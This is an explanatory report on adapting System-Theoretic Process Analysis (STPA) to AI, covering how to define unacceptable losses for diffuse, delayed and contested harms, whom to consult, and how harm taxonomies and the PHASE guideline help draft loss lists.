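# Defining unacceptable losses when AI harms are diffuse, delayed and contested

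## What a loss is in hazard analysis, and where agreement is needed

In hazard analysis, safety engineers work out how a system could cause harm and change its design or operating rules before it does. The older techniques look mainly for parts that could fail, but some accidents involve no failed part. The handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018) describes several. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, the sensors in them registered a touchdown that had not happened, and the software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors and software had both worked as built. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and John Thomas developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents of this sort before they happen.

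An STPA analysis begins with a list of losses, meaning outcomes that a system's stakeholders refuse to accept. For an airliner the list is short and hardly anyone would dispute it. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which presents a guideline for applying STPA to AI, points out that engineers have traditionally used the method where people already agree on what is unsafe, and that no such agreement exists about harms from AI. A chatbot may leave millions of people slightly worse informed without killing anyone. A tutoring program may weaken pupils' writing in ways that show only years later, and some teachers will argue that writing unaided matters less than it used to. Whether anyone can write a usable loss list for harms like these depends on how much agreement the list requires, and Leveson's own texts support two different answers to that question.

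### From a loss to a safety constraint

Under the handbook's definition, a loss involves something stakeholders value and is unacceptable to them. Leveson and Thomas give the examples of death, injury, property damage, pollution, mission failure, damage to reputation and leaks of sensitive information. A stakeholder is anyone with something of value at risk from the system, whether or not they build, buy or use it.

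A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are at their worst. It has to be a state that the designers or operators can do something about, and so analysts must first draw a system boundary, the line between what those people can control and the environment. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with a nuclear power plant. A release of radioactive material, a nearby city and the direction of the wind may together cost lives. Engineers cannot control the wind and perhaps cannot move the city, but they can control the release, and the release is therefore the hazard. A safety constraint is a condition that the system must satisfy so that the hazard does not arise. Analysts usually get it by turning the hazard round, as in the handbook's aircraft example:

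- Loss: loss of life or injury to people.
- Hazard: aircraft violate the minimum separation standards in flight.
- Safety constraint: aircraft must keep the minimum separation from other aircraft and objects.

When two aircraft come too close, whether they collide depends on visibility, weather and the pilots' attention, as Leveson (2011) explains in *Engineering a Safer World*. The designer of a collision-avoidance system controls none of these, but does control the separation between aircraft. If aircraft still come too close, a further constraint requires someone or something to detect the violation and act to prevent a collision. An airline exists to fly aircraft, so "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, even though every crash begins in that state. Similarly, "pupils use the AI tutoring program" cannot be a hazard in a school that bought the program for them to use. An analyst who fears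 for the pupils' skills has to name a narrower state that the school could do without.

In the first of STPA's four steps, analysts write down losses, hazards and constraints. In the second, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what can give orders to whom and what information comes back. For example, air traffic control instructs the flight crew, the crew commands the aircraft's automation, the automation moves the physical parts, and each level reports back to the one above. In the third step, analysts ask when each order would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas list four ways: the order does not come; it comes when it should not; it comes too early, too late or out of sequence; or it lasts too long or stops too soon. In their wheel braking example, one unsafe action is the automatic brake controller sending no brake command while a landed aircraft is still rolling. In the fourth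 step, analysts explain how that could happen. On a wet runway, the wheels may skim over the water and barely turn, so the controller receives no sign of a touchdown and operates as if the aircraft were still in the air. Designers then draw their requirements from such scenarios.

Leveson and Thomas note that the second and third steps work the same way whether the analysis concerns safety, security or privacy. Most of what is specific to a kind of harm therefore enters at the start, when analysts define the losses.

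### Who supplies the losses

In the handbook's method, analysts identify losses by naming the stakeholders, asking what they value and want to achieve, and turning each value or goal into a loss. This last step is straightforward for an electricity company, which wants to generate power, so "loss of power generation" goes on the list. People also value an informed public, but "loss of an informed public" does not specify what an analyst would have to observe to conclude that the loss had occurred.

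The definition does not exclude such items. The handbook's sample list of losses includes loss of customer satisfaction as well as loss of life. Other work goes further. *E-LENS* (2025), which adapts STPA to the ethics of AI, counts loss of fairness among the states that stakeholders find unacceptable, and Koopman (2025), writing on safety cases, includes "negative societal externalities" in the definition of a loss. Rismani and colleagues give the broadest definition, in which a loss occurs when someone disregards or violates a stakeholder's value.

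In practice, a smaller group decides which losses go on the list. According to Leveson's book, the customer generally defines what counts as an accident, and occasionally the government does where an agency regulates the system. Definitions can also come from user groups, insurance companies, professional societies and industry standards. Some agencies dictate what must be considered. The US Department of Defense, for example, requires makers of nuclear weapons to consider four named hazards, including an accident that produces a nuclear yield. A company that is free to build what it likes will consider liability and the cost of accidents.

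All of these suppliers are backed by an organisation, a contract or a claim for damages. Airline passengers have little direct say, but regulators and insurers represent them fairly well because a crash is visible and expensive. Nobody insures a population against being slightly less informed than it would otherwise have been. The usual channels will therefore tend to miss harms that are diffuse, delayed or contested, even though the definition of a loss allows for them.

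### Agreeing on losses, or letting anyone add one

Leveson's book says the first step in any safety effort "involves agreeing on the types of accidents or ...". Leveson adds that there is no right or wrong set of hazards, only one that the stakeholders agree is important to avoid. Leveson and Thomas give a different rule in the handbook's tips for avoiding common mistakes, where they write that losses can include "any loss that is unacceptable to any stakeholder".

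If stakeholders must agree before a loss is listed, a vendor can keep "pupils lose the ability to write unaided" off the list by declining to agree, whereas a single parent can add it if one objecting stakeholder is enough.

One way to reconcile the texts is to note that the stakeholders in the book agree on which losses to consider, and a person can accept that an analysis should consider a loss without sharing the values behind it. Leveson's loss list for a spacecraft sent to explore an icy moon supports this reading. It includes the killing or mutation of organisms there by biological agents from Earth, with the proviso "if they exist". It also includes the possibility that a later mission mistakes organisms from Earth for native ones, which would be a false belief held years afterwards by people outside the project. The engineers attached a written rationale to both entries and continued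 their work without first having to establish that the moon was inhabited.

Keeping a disputed loss in an STPA analysis also takes fairly little effort. Analysts record which losses each hazard leads to, and link each constraint and unsafe action to its hazard. If the stakeholders later remove a loss, anyone can see which constraints depended on it alone and which ones remain because they also protect something else. Each additional loss still takes time to analyze, and the handbook allows analysts to leave losses out if they document the exclusion. A powerful stakeholder may still get a loss excluded this way, but there will be a written record of it.

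Leveson's most recent texts largely keep the earlier definitions. In *Safety-III* (January 2026), Leveson described safety as freedom from unacceptable losses "as identified by the system stakeholders", while noting that some fields and countries speak of acceptable risk instead. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (April 2026), Leveson kept the same four steps, had stakeholders identify and categorise the losses, and argued that the underlying theory can apply to almost any type of loss, including damage to reputation. Neither text includes a procedure for when stakeholders identify different losses.

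The wording on hazards has loosened, though. The April paper describes a hazard as a state in which, under some conditions, a loss "can occur", whereas the book and the handbook use "will lead to". The book argues against defining a hazard as something that can lead to an accident, because almost any state can. The stricter wording is safer to keep for AI, because nearly every use of a chatbot could conceivably lead to some harm.

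### Where a list without agreement runs out

A list of losses can include items that different people want on it for different reasons, and even items that conflict. Somebody has to resolve those conflicts once design begins, because a design cannot stay neutral between conflicting losses.

Agreement is needed first on thresholds. "Aircraft must keep the minimum separation" is a usable constraint only because aviation authorities have set the minimum. In their braking example, Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" in place of the number of seconds and leave the engineers to supply it. The idea is old in the field. Ladkin quotes a 1995 definition by Leveson in which an accident is an event that results in at least "a specified level of loss".

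One death is enough to count as a loss, so loss of life can be listed without a threshold. Loss of skill needs one, because everybody loses some skills over a lifetime and the phrase alone does not specify what would be unacceptable. This weakens the claim that anyone may add a loss without agreement, but does not refute it, because the person who adds the loss can propose a threshold and others can record a different one. However, analysts cannot test a design against both thresholds and report a single verdict.

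The ranking of losses also has to be settled, because a ranking is useful only if the people who act on it accept it or have to obey it. The handbook allows stakeholders to rank losses, and in the book Leveson sorts one robot's losses into severity levels. Koopman defines risk as a combination of the probability of a loss and the importance of its consequences to stakeholders, so two stakeholders who agree on every probability can still compute different risks.

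Trade-offs are the hardest of these because the options exclude one another. Leveson's book gives the example of train doors, which must stay closed unless the train is standing properly at a platform, but must open anywhere for an emergency evacuation. Both constraints protect passengers, and designers reconcile them by writing an exception for emergencies. Medical trade-offs can be harder to resolve. In *Safety-III*, Leveson observes that leaving a patient untreated may be as dangerous as a high-risk treatment, and suggests giving the people who must choose as much information and help as possible.

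None of this requires everyone to agree, and in engineering someone with authority often decides instead. Leveson's book reproduces a safety policy of the kind NASA uses, under which contractors document any hazard they cannot eliminate and present it to the customer for acceptance. This works when there is one customer with the authority to accept the risk on behalf of the people who will bear it. A company that buys a chatbot subscription has no authority to accept risks on behalf of the general public.

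### Diffuse, delayed and contested harms

A diffuse harm consists of effects that are too small to matter or be noticed in any one person, but large in total. The test case is degraded public knowledge, where a population comes to know less or its knowledge becomes less reliable. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes the risk that personalised AI agents could cause this by no longer showing people views unlike their own. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, distinguishes harm to society from harm to individuals and groups, and argues that societal harm cannot be reduced to the other two. If so, asking stakeholders one by one what they stand to lose may never identify it.

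The system boundary is also hard to draw, because each developer controls one product and the harm may come from all of them together. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's trade authority, Kommerskollegium, identifies the same gap in European rules, which address technical risks, illegal content and harm to individuals but not the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems. Engineers have, however, analysed a similar problem. For an MIT report to the US Food and Drug Administration, *System Safety within Laboratory Data Exchanges* (2023), Leveson, Thomas, Harrington and Rose interviewed fifty stakeholders from agencies, laboratories, healthcare organisations and industry, then analysed two hazards: patients receiving less than acceptable care, and loss of trust in laboratory data, which no single laboratory owns.

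A delayed harm becomes visible long after the actions that caused it. The test case here is skill erosion, in which people stop practising a task that AI does for them and later find that they can no longer do it well. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports a "use-now, pay-later effect" among clinicians who plan radiation treatment with AI. Delay weakens the feedback on which the whole control structure depends. A controller corrects its actions by comparing the results it expected with the feedback it receives, and in this case the feedback shows nothing alarming for years. Leveson warns in *Safety-III* that delays between cause and effect can lead to unsafe decisions, and that a long run without losses breeds overconfidence even though the risk is unchanged. The environment also changes in the meantime. In the book's example, builders put a chemical plant far from any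 town, and a town later expands to reach it.

A contested harm is one on which informed people disagree about whether it occurs, what it consists of or how much it matters. Manipulation is the test case, because people who object to a system that exploits their weaknesses to steer their choices rarely agree on where persuasion ends. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) lists emotional manipulation by AI companions among documented harms, in the same entry as designs that maximise engagement, though a product manager might consider such designs good. The difficulty arises in deriving a loss from a value. Nearly everyone values making up their own mind, but people would word the corresponding loss in incompatible ways.

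Most real cases combine diffuse, delayed and contested harm. For example, public knowledge can decay slowly, and people often disagree about whether a given loss of skill is a harm at all.

### Four kinds of dispute

"Contested" covers several different quarrels, and an analyst who cannot tell them apart will reach for the wrong remedy.

Some disputes are about facts, such as whether clinicians who plan treatment with AI become worse at planning without it. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* includes in its evidence an informal exercise in which the researchers asked a couple of treatment planners to make a plan from scratch. This raises the worry but is too little evidence to measure the effect, so a sceptic can fairly ask for more, and better studies could settle the question. Meanwhile, the worst-case rule in STPA lets analysts proceed with less evidence. They need to show, with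 a believable mechanism, that a hazard would lead to the loss under some bad set of conditions, but they don't need to show how likely those conditions are.

People who agree on the data can still disagree about what counts as a loss. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* treats the weakening of a user's own critical thinking as a risk in itself. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) argues that the risk is the unstructured delegation that leads to deskilling, not deskilling itself, and that the aim should be to guide cognitive change rather than prevent it. People holding these two views could look at the same pupils' test scores and disagree about whether a loss had occurred. More testing will not settle this, so they need to write out what each side means by the loss, and possibly list two losses instead of one.

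People may also agree on the facts and the concept but disagree about how much each loss matters. One radiation oncologist quoted in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* wanted AI to do the grunt work, but not if doctors lost their instincts as a result. A hospital manager with a waiting list might agree and still give priority to the hours saved. Both losses can go on the list, but people will disagree again when someone has to rank them or choose a design.

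The last kind of dispute is over who counts as a stakeholder. If any stakeholder may list any loss, the list depends on who is admitted to the group, and a developer can avoid an awkward loss by not inviting the person who would raise it. Usual practice favours the developer. According to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), analysts typically carry out STPA with direct stakeholders such as designers, managers, policymakers, engineers and operators. The researchers set out to include indirect stakeholders as well, for their commitment to the public interest and their different expertise. Because the method is complex, they asked these participants to concentrate on the second step, mapping the system. In their description of the first step, where the losses are named, analysts still consult direct stakeholders.

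## Deciding whose losses count and asking them

Every loss in an STPA analysis comes from a stakeholder, so whoever picks the stakeholders decides much of the analysis before anyone draws a diagram. Suppose only a school and a software vendor take part in analysing a tutoring program. The school wants good marks and the vendor wants its contract renewed, so they list falling marks, leaked pupil data and a lost contract. The loss of pupils' ability to write unaided gets onto the list only if someone who worries about it takes part. The later steps are a poor time to add it, because by then the analysts are looking for the causes of losses they have already listed.

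Such an omission is also hard to discover later, because analysts don't record excluding a loss that nobody proposed. They could help by also listing the groups they thought of but did not consult.

### The people analysts tend to leave out

The stakeholders of a popular chatbot could include most of a country's population, so analysts have to work with samples and spokespeople. Four groups are easy to miss.

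People who never use an AI product can still be harmed by it. A pupil who writes every essay without AI competes for marks with classmates who use it, and the vendor's customer research will not reach that pupil because they have no account. Organisations such as parents' associations, trade unions and consumer groups already bargain or campaign for such people and can speak for them, much as Ralph Nader spoke for motorists in the 1960s.

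People subject to a decision are much easier to find, because the organisation making the decision has their names on file. A welfare office that assesses claims with software could write to its claimants. Failing that, it could ask legal aid lawyers, claimants' groups or an ombudsman (a public official who mediates between citizens and the administration). These intermediaries know the problems well, though mainly from people who came to them for help.

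Some of the people who will bear future losses are children now, and others are not yet born. Analysts can ask today's pupils, who will be adults in fifteen years, but a ten-year-old cannot say which skills will turn out to matter. Analysts can learn that from university teachers and employers, who see what each year's school leavers cannot do. Someone has to speak for people not yet born. In Wales, the Future Generations Commissioner does this by advising public bodies. The engineers who planned Leveson's icy-moon mission did it themselves when they listed a loss that would fall on later scientists. If such a representative guesses wrong about what later generations will want, nobody can correct the mistake. The guess is safest for losses that would be hard to reverse, since those would matter to people with many different aims.

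The public as a whole is the hardest group to consult, because a thousand interviews about personal experience could miss a loss that no individual notices. Parliaments, election authorities, statistics offices and public health agencies are better placed to notice such losses, because their work covers whole populations.

Analysts who cannot consult anyone may turn to published research for a list of who gets hurt, but the research on AI safety is a narrow source. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) examined 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, 246 (11%) mentioned harm to people or social groups in the abstract. Eight mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Among papers on AI ethics, 78% mentioned harm to people.

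Some of this gap follows from the definitions. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, and Silva instructed it to count as safety only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, so most research on social bias was classified as ethics. The model also did not count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people, so a paper about preventing human extinction could be classified as mentioning no such harm. However, one measure does not depend on the sorting. Of 254 papers that focused on race, three described the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. The 77 papers that named Black communities were all classified as ethics, and 21% of them used data from participants, compared with 1% of safety papers.

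Safety tests show a similar gap. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 standard tests and placed only five in a category for known problems that safety testers seldom pick up, such as unequal harm to vulnerable groups. An analysis team that takes its list of stakeholders from the safety literature will therefore start with very few, so it also needs to read the ethics literature.

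### Outsiders in a safety analysis: the Avola study

In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, researchers at TU Delft asked outsiders to help with an STPA analysis of a Dutch city's welfare software. The software, Avola, applies the written rules on benefits to a claimant's data and recommends whether the person is eligible. A caseworker then decides. Avola is a rule engine. People translated the law into software by hand, and legal experts checked the translation.

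Eight people took part. Four worked for the municipality, three on algorithm governance and one as the product owner for Avola. Two came from the municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society groups, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Open State Foundation. The researchers interviewed the municipal staff and held a brainstorming session with the other four about the city's algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms it uses. They then ran two three-hour mapping workshops, one for municipal staff and one for the other participants. Two of the municipal staff gave interviews only, so six people took part in the workshops.

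Each of the six received a large printed draft of the control structure around Avola and a worksheet with eleven questions. They spent 40 minutes marking up the map on their own and another 40 comparing notes with their group. The researchers then merged the six maps into one. The civil society staff added routes of complaint that the register omits, such as the data protection authority and the civil courts. Municipal staff added the political bodies above the software, from the city's aldermen up to the national senate. The ombudsman staff added the least, mainly youth organisations and counsellors a claimant might turn to.

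The researchers then wrote the safety analysis, and the excerpt they published traces three losses:

- denial of benefits eligibility
- deterioration of the system's performance
- inability to contest a decision.

The participants' knowledge shows most clearly in the scenarios of how these losses could occur. An ombudsman staff member suggested that Avola might work from out-of-date data. In the resulting scenario, a caseworker trusts the software because it "implements the law", misses the error and refuses someone who is entitled to help. The claimant complains, but the municipality may handle complaints one at a time and never notice a pattern. An official assessment form included a question about how the municipality measured Avola's errors, and the answer given was that they were too marginal to quantify.

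The study is weaker as evidence about how to define losses. The participants mapped the system, but the researchers wrote the losses, and the wording has problems as a result. Avola also denies eligibility when it correctly turns down an applicant, so the first loss needs the word "wrongful", which the researchers use elsewhere in the paper. Deteriorating performance is a state of the system that can lead to wrongful refusals, so by the handbook's definitions it is a hazard rather than a loss.

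No benefit claimant took part either. The researchers reasoned that people who suffer harm often need technical or legal expertise to make their case, and that ombudsmen and campaigners already act for them. That is a fair reason to invite ombudsmen, but it doesn't explain leaving claimants out of the first step, which only requires knowing what one stands to lose. A claimant might have listed losses that don't obviously follow from "inability to contest a decision", such as weeks without rent money while a complaint was pending, or the shame of having to prove poverty twice.

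The ombudsman staff had a more basic complaint. One said their work "is more about the human interest", while the map showed the system's point of view, which was a completely different way of thinking. The other noted that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. The researchers agreed and wrote that system maps are unlikely to address the concerns of affected citizens.

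The objection is right about the control structure diagram, which has no place for what a refusal does to a family. STPA's list of losses does, but the researchers asked the people who knew most about claimants' lives to help with the diagram, the task that suited them least. Ombudsmen and claimants could instead write the list of losses first, which they could do in an afternoon, and engineers could then draw the diagram.

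### Other ways to ask

Few projects have asked outsiders to write losses for a hazard analysis, but several have asked members of the public what they fear from AI or how it should behave. The same methods can also be used to ask people which losses a hazard analysis should include.

Community workshops bring together people who share a situation. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), sixteen attendees of a single conference examined four invented AI systems for harms to queer people. All had technical backgrounds, and no one audited the same systems without community input, so the study does not show whether the workshop found harms that a conventional audit would miss. In *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026), Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues asked residents of Los Angeles County about a proposed tool for assessing wildfire risk and turned the answers into design constraints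 before anyone had built a model. Privacy and data security were the most common concerns, at 64%, and 66% named cost as the main obstacle to following the tool's advice. Engineers might not think of that obstacle. Although developers cannot control the price of a fireproof roof, they can make sure the tool does not recommend only measures that people cannot afford.

Surveys reach more people for less money. For *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) recruited 295 US adults, balanced across ethnic and age groups, and described to them an AI system much like today's and a stronger one five to ten years away. Each participant chose one use for it, then wrote down who might suffer if people misused it, if it worked badly, and if nobody built it at all. When asked about misuse, 13% named manipulation, about as many named misinformation, and 10% named overreliance. Lay people therefore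 named versions of all three of this report's test cases without prompting. They less often mentioned environmental costs and the treatment of workers who label training data, both of which experts often raise. GPT-4 coded three quarters of the answers, and its agreement with human coders was only moderate to substantial, so the percentages are rough.

Focus groups let people explain their views. For *STELA*, a Google DeepMind project, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight 90-minute sessions with women and with Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants in the United States. A moderator showed them invented chatbot dialogues that were neither plainly harmless nor plainly offensive, and asked what was wrong with the replies. Two of the researchers turned the comments into rules. For example, when a participant said that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean",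 they wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. About a fifth of the final 38 rules concerned impartiality, a category with no entries in the published rules for Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2. Human rights and existential risk appeared in developers' rules but never came up in the groups. Because the dialogues were about offensive speech, this is weak evidence about whether participants cared about those topics.

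A public vote can include a thousand people or more. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked a sample of US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant entries, which left 275 statements. The most widely supported became a "constitution", a list of principles that Anthropic's training method teaches a model to follow. Roughly half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own list. A model trained on the public's version showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's list on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and did equally well in language and mathematics.

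The researchers also discarded some proposals, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", because no constitution could bring them about. Analysts who borrow this method should keep such entries, since only hazards, not losses, have to be within the designers' control.

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about a thousand people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several delicate questions. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model that applied the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. The rankings matched about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

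| Project | People | Time and pay | Who wrote the final text | Effect on a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* | 8, of whom 6 drew maps | 3-hour workshop | Researchers | None reported |
| Mun and colleagues | 295 | 25 minutes, about $4 each | Researchers, with GPT-4 | None reported |
| Bergman and colleagues | 44 | 2 hours, $150 each | Researchers; outside experts checked it | None; no model has used the rules |
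| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 | Online statements and votes | Participants; researchers merged and reworded | One experimental model |
| OpenAI | About 1,000 | 5 to 20 questions each | Researchers and a model; internal reviewers approved it | Some changes to the Model Spec |

Payments to participants totaled about $1,200 for the survey and $6,600 for the focus groups, not counting the cost of staff, moderators and experts. A company with the money to train a chatbot can afford either method, so cost is not a good reason to skip consulting people.

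In a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group of residents hears evidence over several days, debates it and votes on recommendations. None of these projects held one. Bergman and colleagues came closest, but did not ask their groups to reach a common view. Huang and colleagues cite assemblies as a tool of deliberative theory, whose supporters want people to weigh reasons together and distrust simply adding up preferences. An assembly would suit damage to the public as a whole, the loss that individuals are least able to report, because its members have time to think beyond their own lives and are instructed to do so. It is also the slowest and most expensive option, so a developer that releases a new model every few months would have to convene one for a class of products and reuse the result.

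### Objections to asking the public

A common worry is that participation is only for show. Mona Sloane and three co-authors called this "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), and warned that community involvement can exploit the people who give their time. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) extends the criticism to opinion surveys about AI, where talk of representative samples can create an illusion of rigour. The word "participatory" is also used broadly. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) apply it to a process in which more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy leaders drew up a research agenda that fed into a French government summit. One gap they identified was the lack of ways for the communities most affected by AI to take part.

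The table largely supports the critics. The organisers wrote the final text in four of the five projects, and in the fifth they could merge and reword it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that AI companies have explored democratic input without meaningfully adopting it. That is a little harsh on OpenAI, which amended a document that governs its products and says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in public feedback. But its own reviewers chose which proposals to adopt, defer or set aside, and the company did not check the final wording with the people whose views it was meant to express.

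Analysts could make token consultation harder in a hazard analysis by sending the drafted losses back to the people they consulted, asking whether the wording is right, and giving a written reason for every proposed loss they leave out. Participants would still have no power over the design, but they could show what they had asked for.

In *Against "democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that wider participation duplicates existing democratic institutions, that it uses resources in ways that create new injustices, and that participants also overlook moral problems. Himmelreich would prefer to make existing public bodies more democratic. The Delft researchers cite Himmelreich when explaining why they turned to ombudsmen and campaigners.

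The evidence gives this argument some support. Campaigners in the Avola study knew of complaint routes that few claimants would have found. The survey respondents seldom thought of the workers who label data, and Bergman and colleagues concede that public input may conflict with human rights and need experts to correct it. But relying on existing institutions works only where suitable ones exist. Dutch claimants can go to an ombudsman, but there is no equivalent for someone whose judgement a chatbot slowly distorts. The usual representatives also tend to miss diffuse or delayed harms. In any case, Himmelreich objects to participation in decisions about AI, and adding a loss to a list decides very little. The argument is stronger later, when somebody must rank the losses or choose between designs.

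Unequal voice is a more practical problem, and it starts with recruitment. Huang and colleagues screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because an earlier trial without the filter had produced poor data. OpenAI required participants to read English. Both choices produce cleaner answers, but they exclude people who might be harmed by AI without having followed the news about it. The organisers' explanations can also tilt the answers of those who remain. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) acknowledges this risk in the introductions to AI that opened its workshops. When there are thousands of contributions, organisers may use a language model to summarise them, but *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites research showing that such summaries systematically underrepresent minority views.

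*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the public constitution amounts to a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues had tried to prevent this by scoring statements so that a large group could not push through a rule that a smaller one rejected. They sorted voters into two groups by their pattern of opinions, estimated the share of each group that agreed with a statement, and multiplied the two shares. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723.

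When applied to a loss list, this safeguard removes losses that should stay. If everyone in one group fears a loss but only a fifth of the other group does, the loss scores 0.2 and is removed, even though the handbook would let a single stakeholder add it. Filtering for consensus makes sense for rules that one chatbot must follow with everybody. Analysts drafting losses should read the statements before any filter removes them, and should leave rules for combining conflicting answers until they have to rank the losses.

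People cannot report a harm they don't perceive. A small loss of knowledge goes unnoticed, and successful manipulation feels like making up one's own mind. The public can still help define losses from diffuse harms, because the first step of STPA is to identify what people would refuse to lose, and they can say that before anything has happened to them. The survey respondents named manipulation while imagining a product that did not exist.

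People consulted about losses need help to look beyond their own experience. OpenAI found that its participants judged each answer in isolation and did not consider effects such as mass political persuasion, so its internal reviewers had to add those. A harm taxonomy, an ordered list of kinds of harm, can prompt people to think more broadly, and so can the choice of question. When Mun and colleagues asked how misuse of an AI application might hurt people, 13% of respondents mentioned damage to learning and human development. When they asked what people would gain if nobody built the application, 43% mentioned human growth and potential, including the skills people would go on learning and a lower dependence on technology. The two categories do not match exactly, but the difference is a good reason for an analyst worried about eroded skills to ask the second question too.

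## Drafting the list from harm taxonomies and standards

Analysts can go through a harm taxonomy category by category to find losses that nobody mentioned during consultation. But an analyst who copies a category such as "environmental harm" onto a loss list still has to work out what it means for the system at hand, including who would suffer the loss.

### From a category to a loss

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) sorts the harms described in 172 papers and reports into five kinds. Representational harms spread demeaning or false beliefs about social groups. Allocative harms deny people money or opportunities. Quality-of-service harms arise when a product works worse for some groups than for others. Interpersonal harms include harassment, lost privacy and damage to well-being. Societal harms affect knowledge, culture, politics, the economy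 or the environment.

To draft losses from these, an analyst takes one category, asks who around this particular system could lose something of that kind, and writes down the person and the thing. The analyst then keeps or strikes the entry and notes why. For a trial run, take the example system that Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, chose because it looks harmless: a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. One pass through the five categories might go like this:

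| Category | Who would lose what | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | An Indigenous community loses recognition of a sacred site that the chatbot presents as a picnic spot | Keep, and ask the community to word it |
| Allocative | Café owners near trails the chatbot never mentions lose customers | Keep; the owners would object |
| Quality-of-service | Wheelchair users end up stranded because "easy" meant easy on foot | Keep; it could cause injury |
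| Interpersonal | Someone hiding from a former partner loses their safety when the partner learns where they walk | Strike; the chatbot shows no user's plans to another. Reopen if developers add sharing |
| Societal | The public loses a nesting site that crowds have trampled | Keep; a trail manager could confirm it |

In the taxonomy, environmental harm mostly concerns mining, energy, water and electronic waste. Asking who would lose what near a trail turned it into damage that a ranger could inspect. Hong and colleagues identified a matching hazard, in which the chatbot recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions.

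It is better to strike an entry for a factual reason about the system, such as "the chatbot shows no user's plans to another," because anyone can check later whether it is still true. Striking an entry as "not important enough" would settle a dispute about values in a table note, and under the handbook's rule, a single stakeholder who finds the loss unacceptable could restore it.

### PHASE and its three classes of loss

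The most detailed attempt to draft losses for AI in this way is PHASE, short for Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems. This is the guideline that Rismani and colleagues wrote after applying STPA to three AI systems. Analysts check three classes of loss in turn:

- Safety-critical losses are death, injury, and damage to property or the environment.
- Performance-related losses arise when the system works less well than people expected, or when a person or organisation loses money or reputation.
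- Sociotechnical losses are the remainder, such as loss of privacy, justice, creativity or a sense of identity.

For the sociotechnical class, analysts under PHASE consult Shelby and colleagues' five categories of harm and the applicable regulations, and return to the stakeholders' values.

The later steps of STPA change less. Rismani and colleagues draw system boundaries around the work of building and using a model instead of around the model itself, because developers choose the data but cannot directly choose what the model learns from it. They also let a component's place in the control structure change. For example, a medical alert is feedback to a doctor who may ignore it, but acts as a controller in a hospital that requires doctors to follow it. Finally, they add scenarios in which safeguards fail to keep up with retraining, an update or a new use.

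The three systems produced these losses:

| System | Safety-critical | Performance-related | Sociotechnical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | Death or injury of the infant | Time; the physician's reputation | Patient privacy |
| Insulin dosing | Death or injury of the patient | Efficiency; money | Quality of life |
| Storyboarding with image models | None | Efficiency; quality; reputation | Creativity; diversity; accessibility |

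The sepsis system, under development at a Dutch hospital, uses linear regression to predict a dangerous infection in premature babies before doctors suspect it. A doctor always makes the final decision. "Loss of life" covers both late diagnoses, which can kill, and needless antibiotics, which do harm of their own. The full analysis in the supplement adds a fifth item, "loss of quality", which combines two separate losses, one in the quality of care that clinicians value and the other in the quality of technology that developers value. Parents appear among the stakeholders, but no item covers a loss specific to them, such as days of fear after a false alarm.

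In the insulin case, a Canadian project is developing an algorithm that learns how much insulin an artificial pancreas should give each patient, with no human approving the doses. Part of the motive is to reduce unequal treatment. Clinical trials often leave out minorities and people with several illnesses, so standard doses suit patients who resemble the participants. Yet unequal treatment is not among the four losses, and it reappears only in the last step, as a scenario in which the developers' training data leave out underrepresented patients. Loss of life covers any one patient who receives a wrong dose, but without an entry for fairness, the list gives analysts no reason to ask whether one group receives most of the wrong doses.

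The insulin analysis also shows that a longer list of losses does not always change the design. Rismani and colleagues linked every hazard in the analysis to all four losses. If a stakeholder persuaded them to delete "loss of money", every safety constraint would remain, because each one also protects the patient's life.

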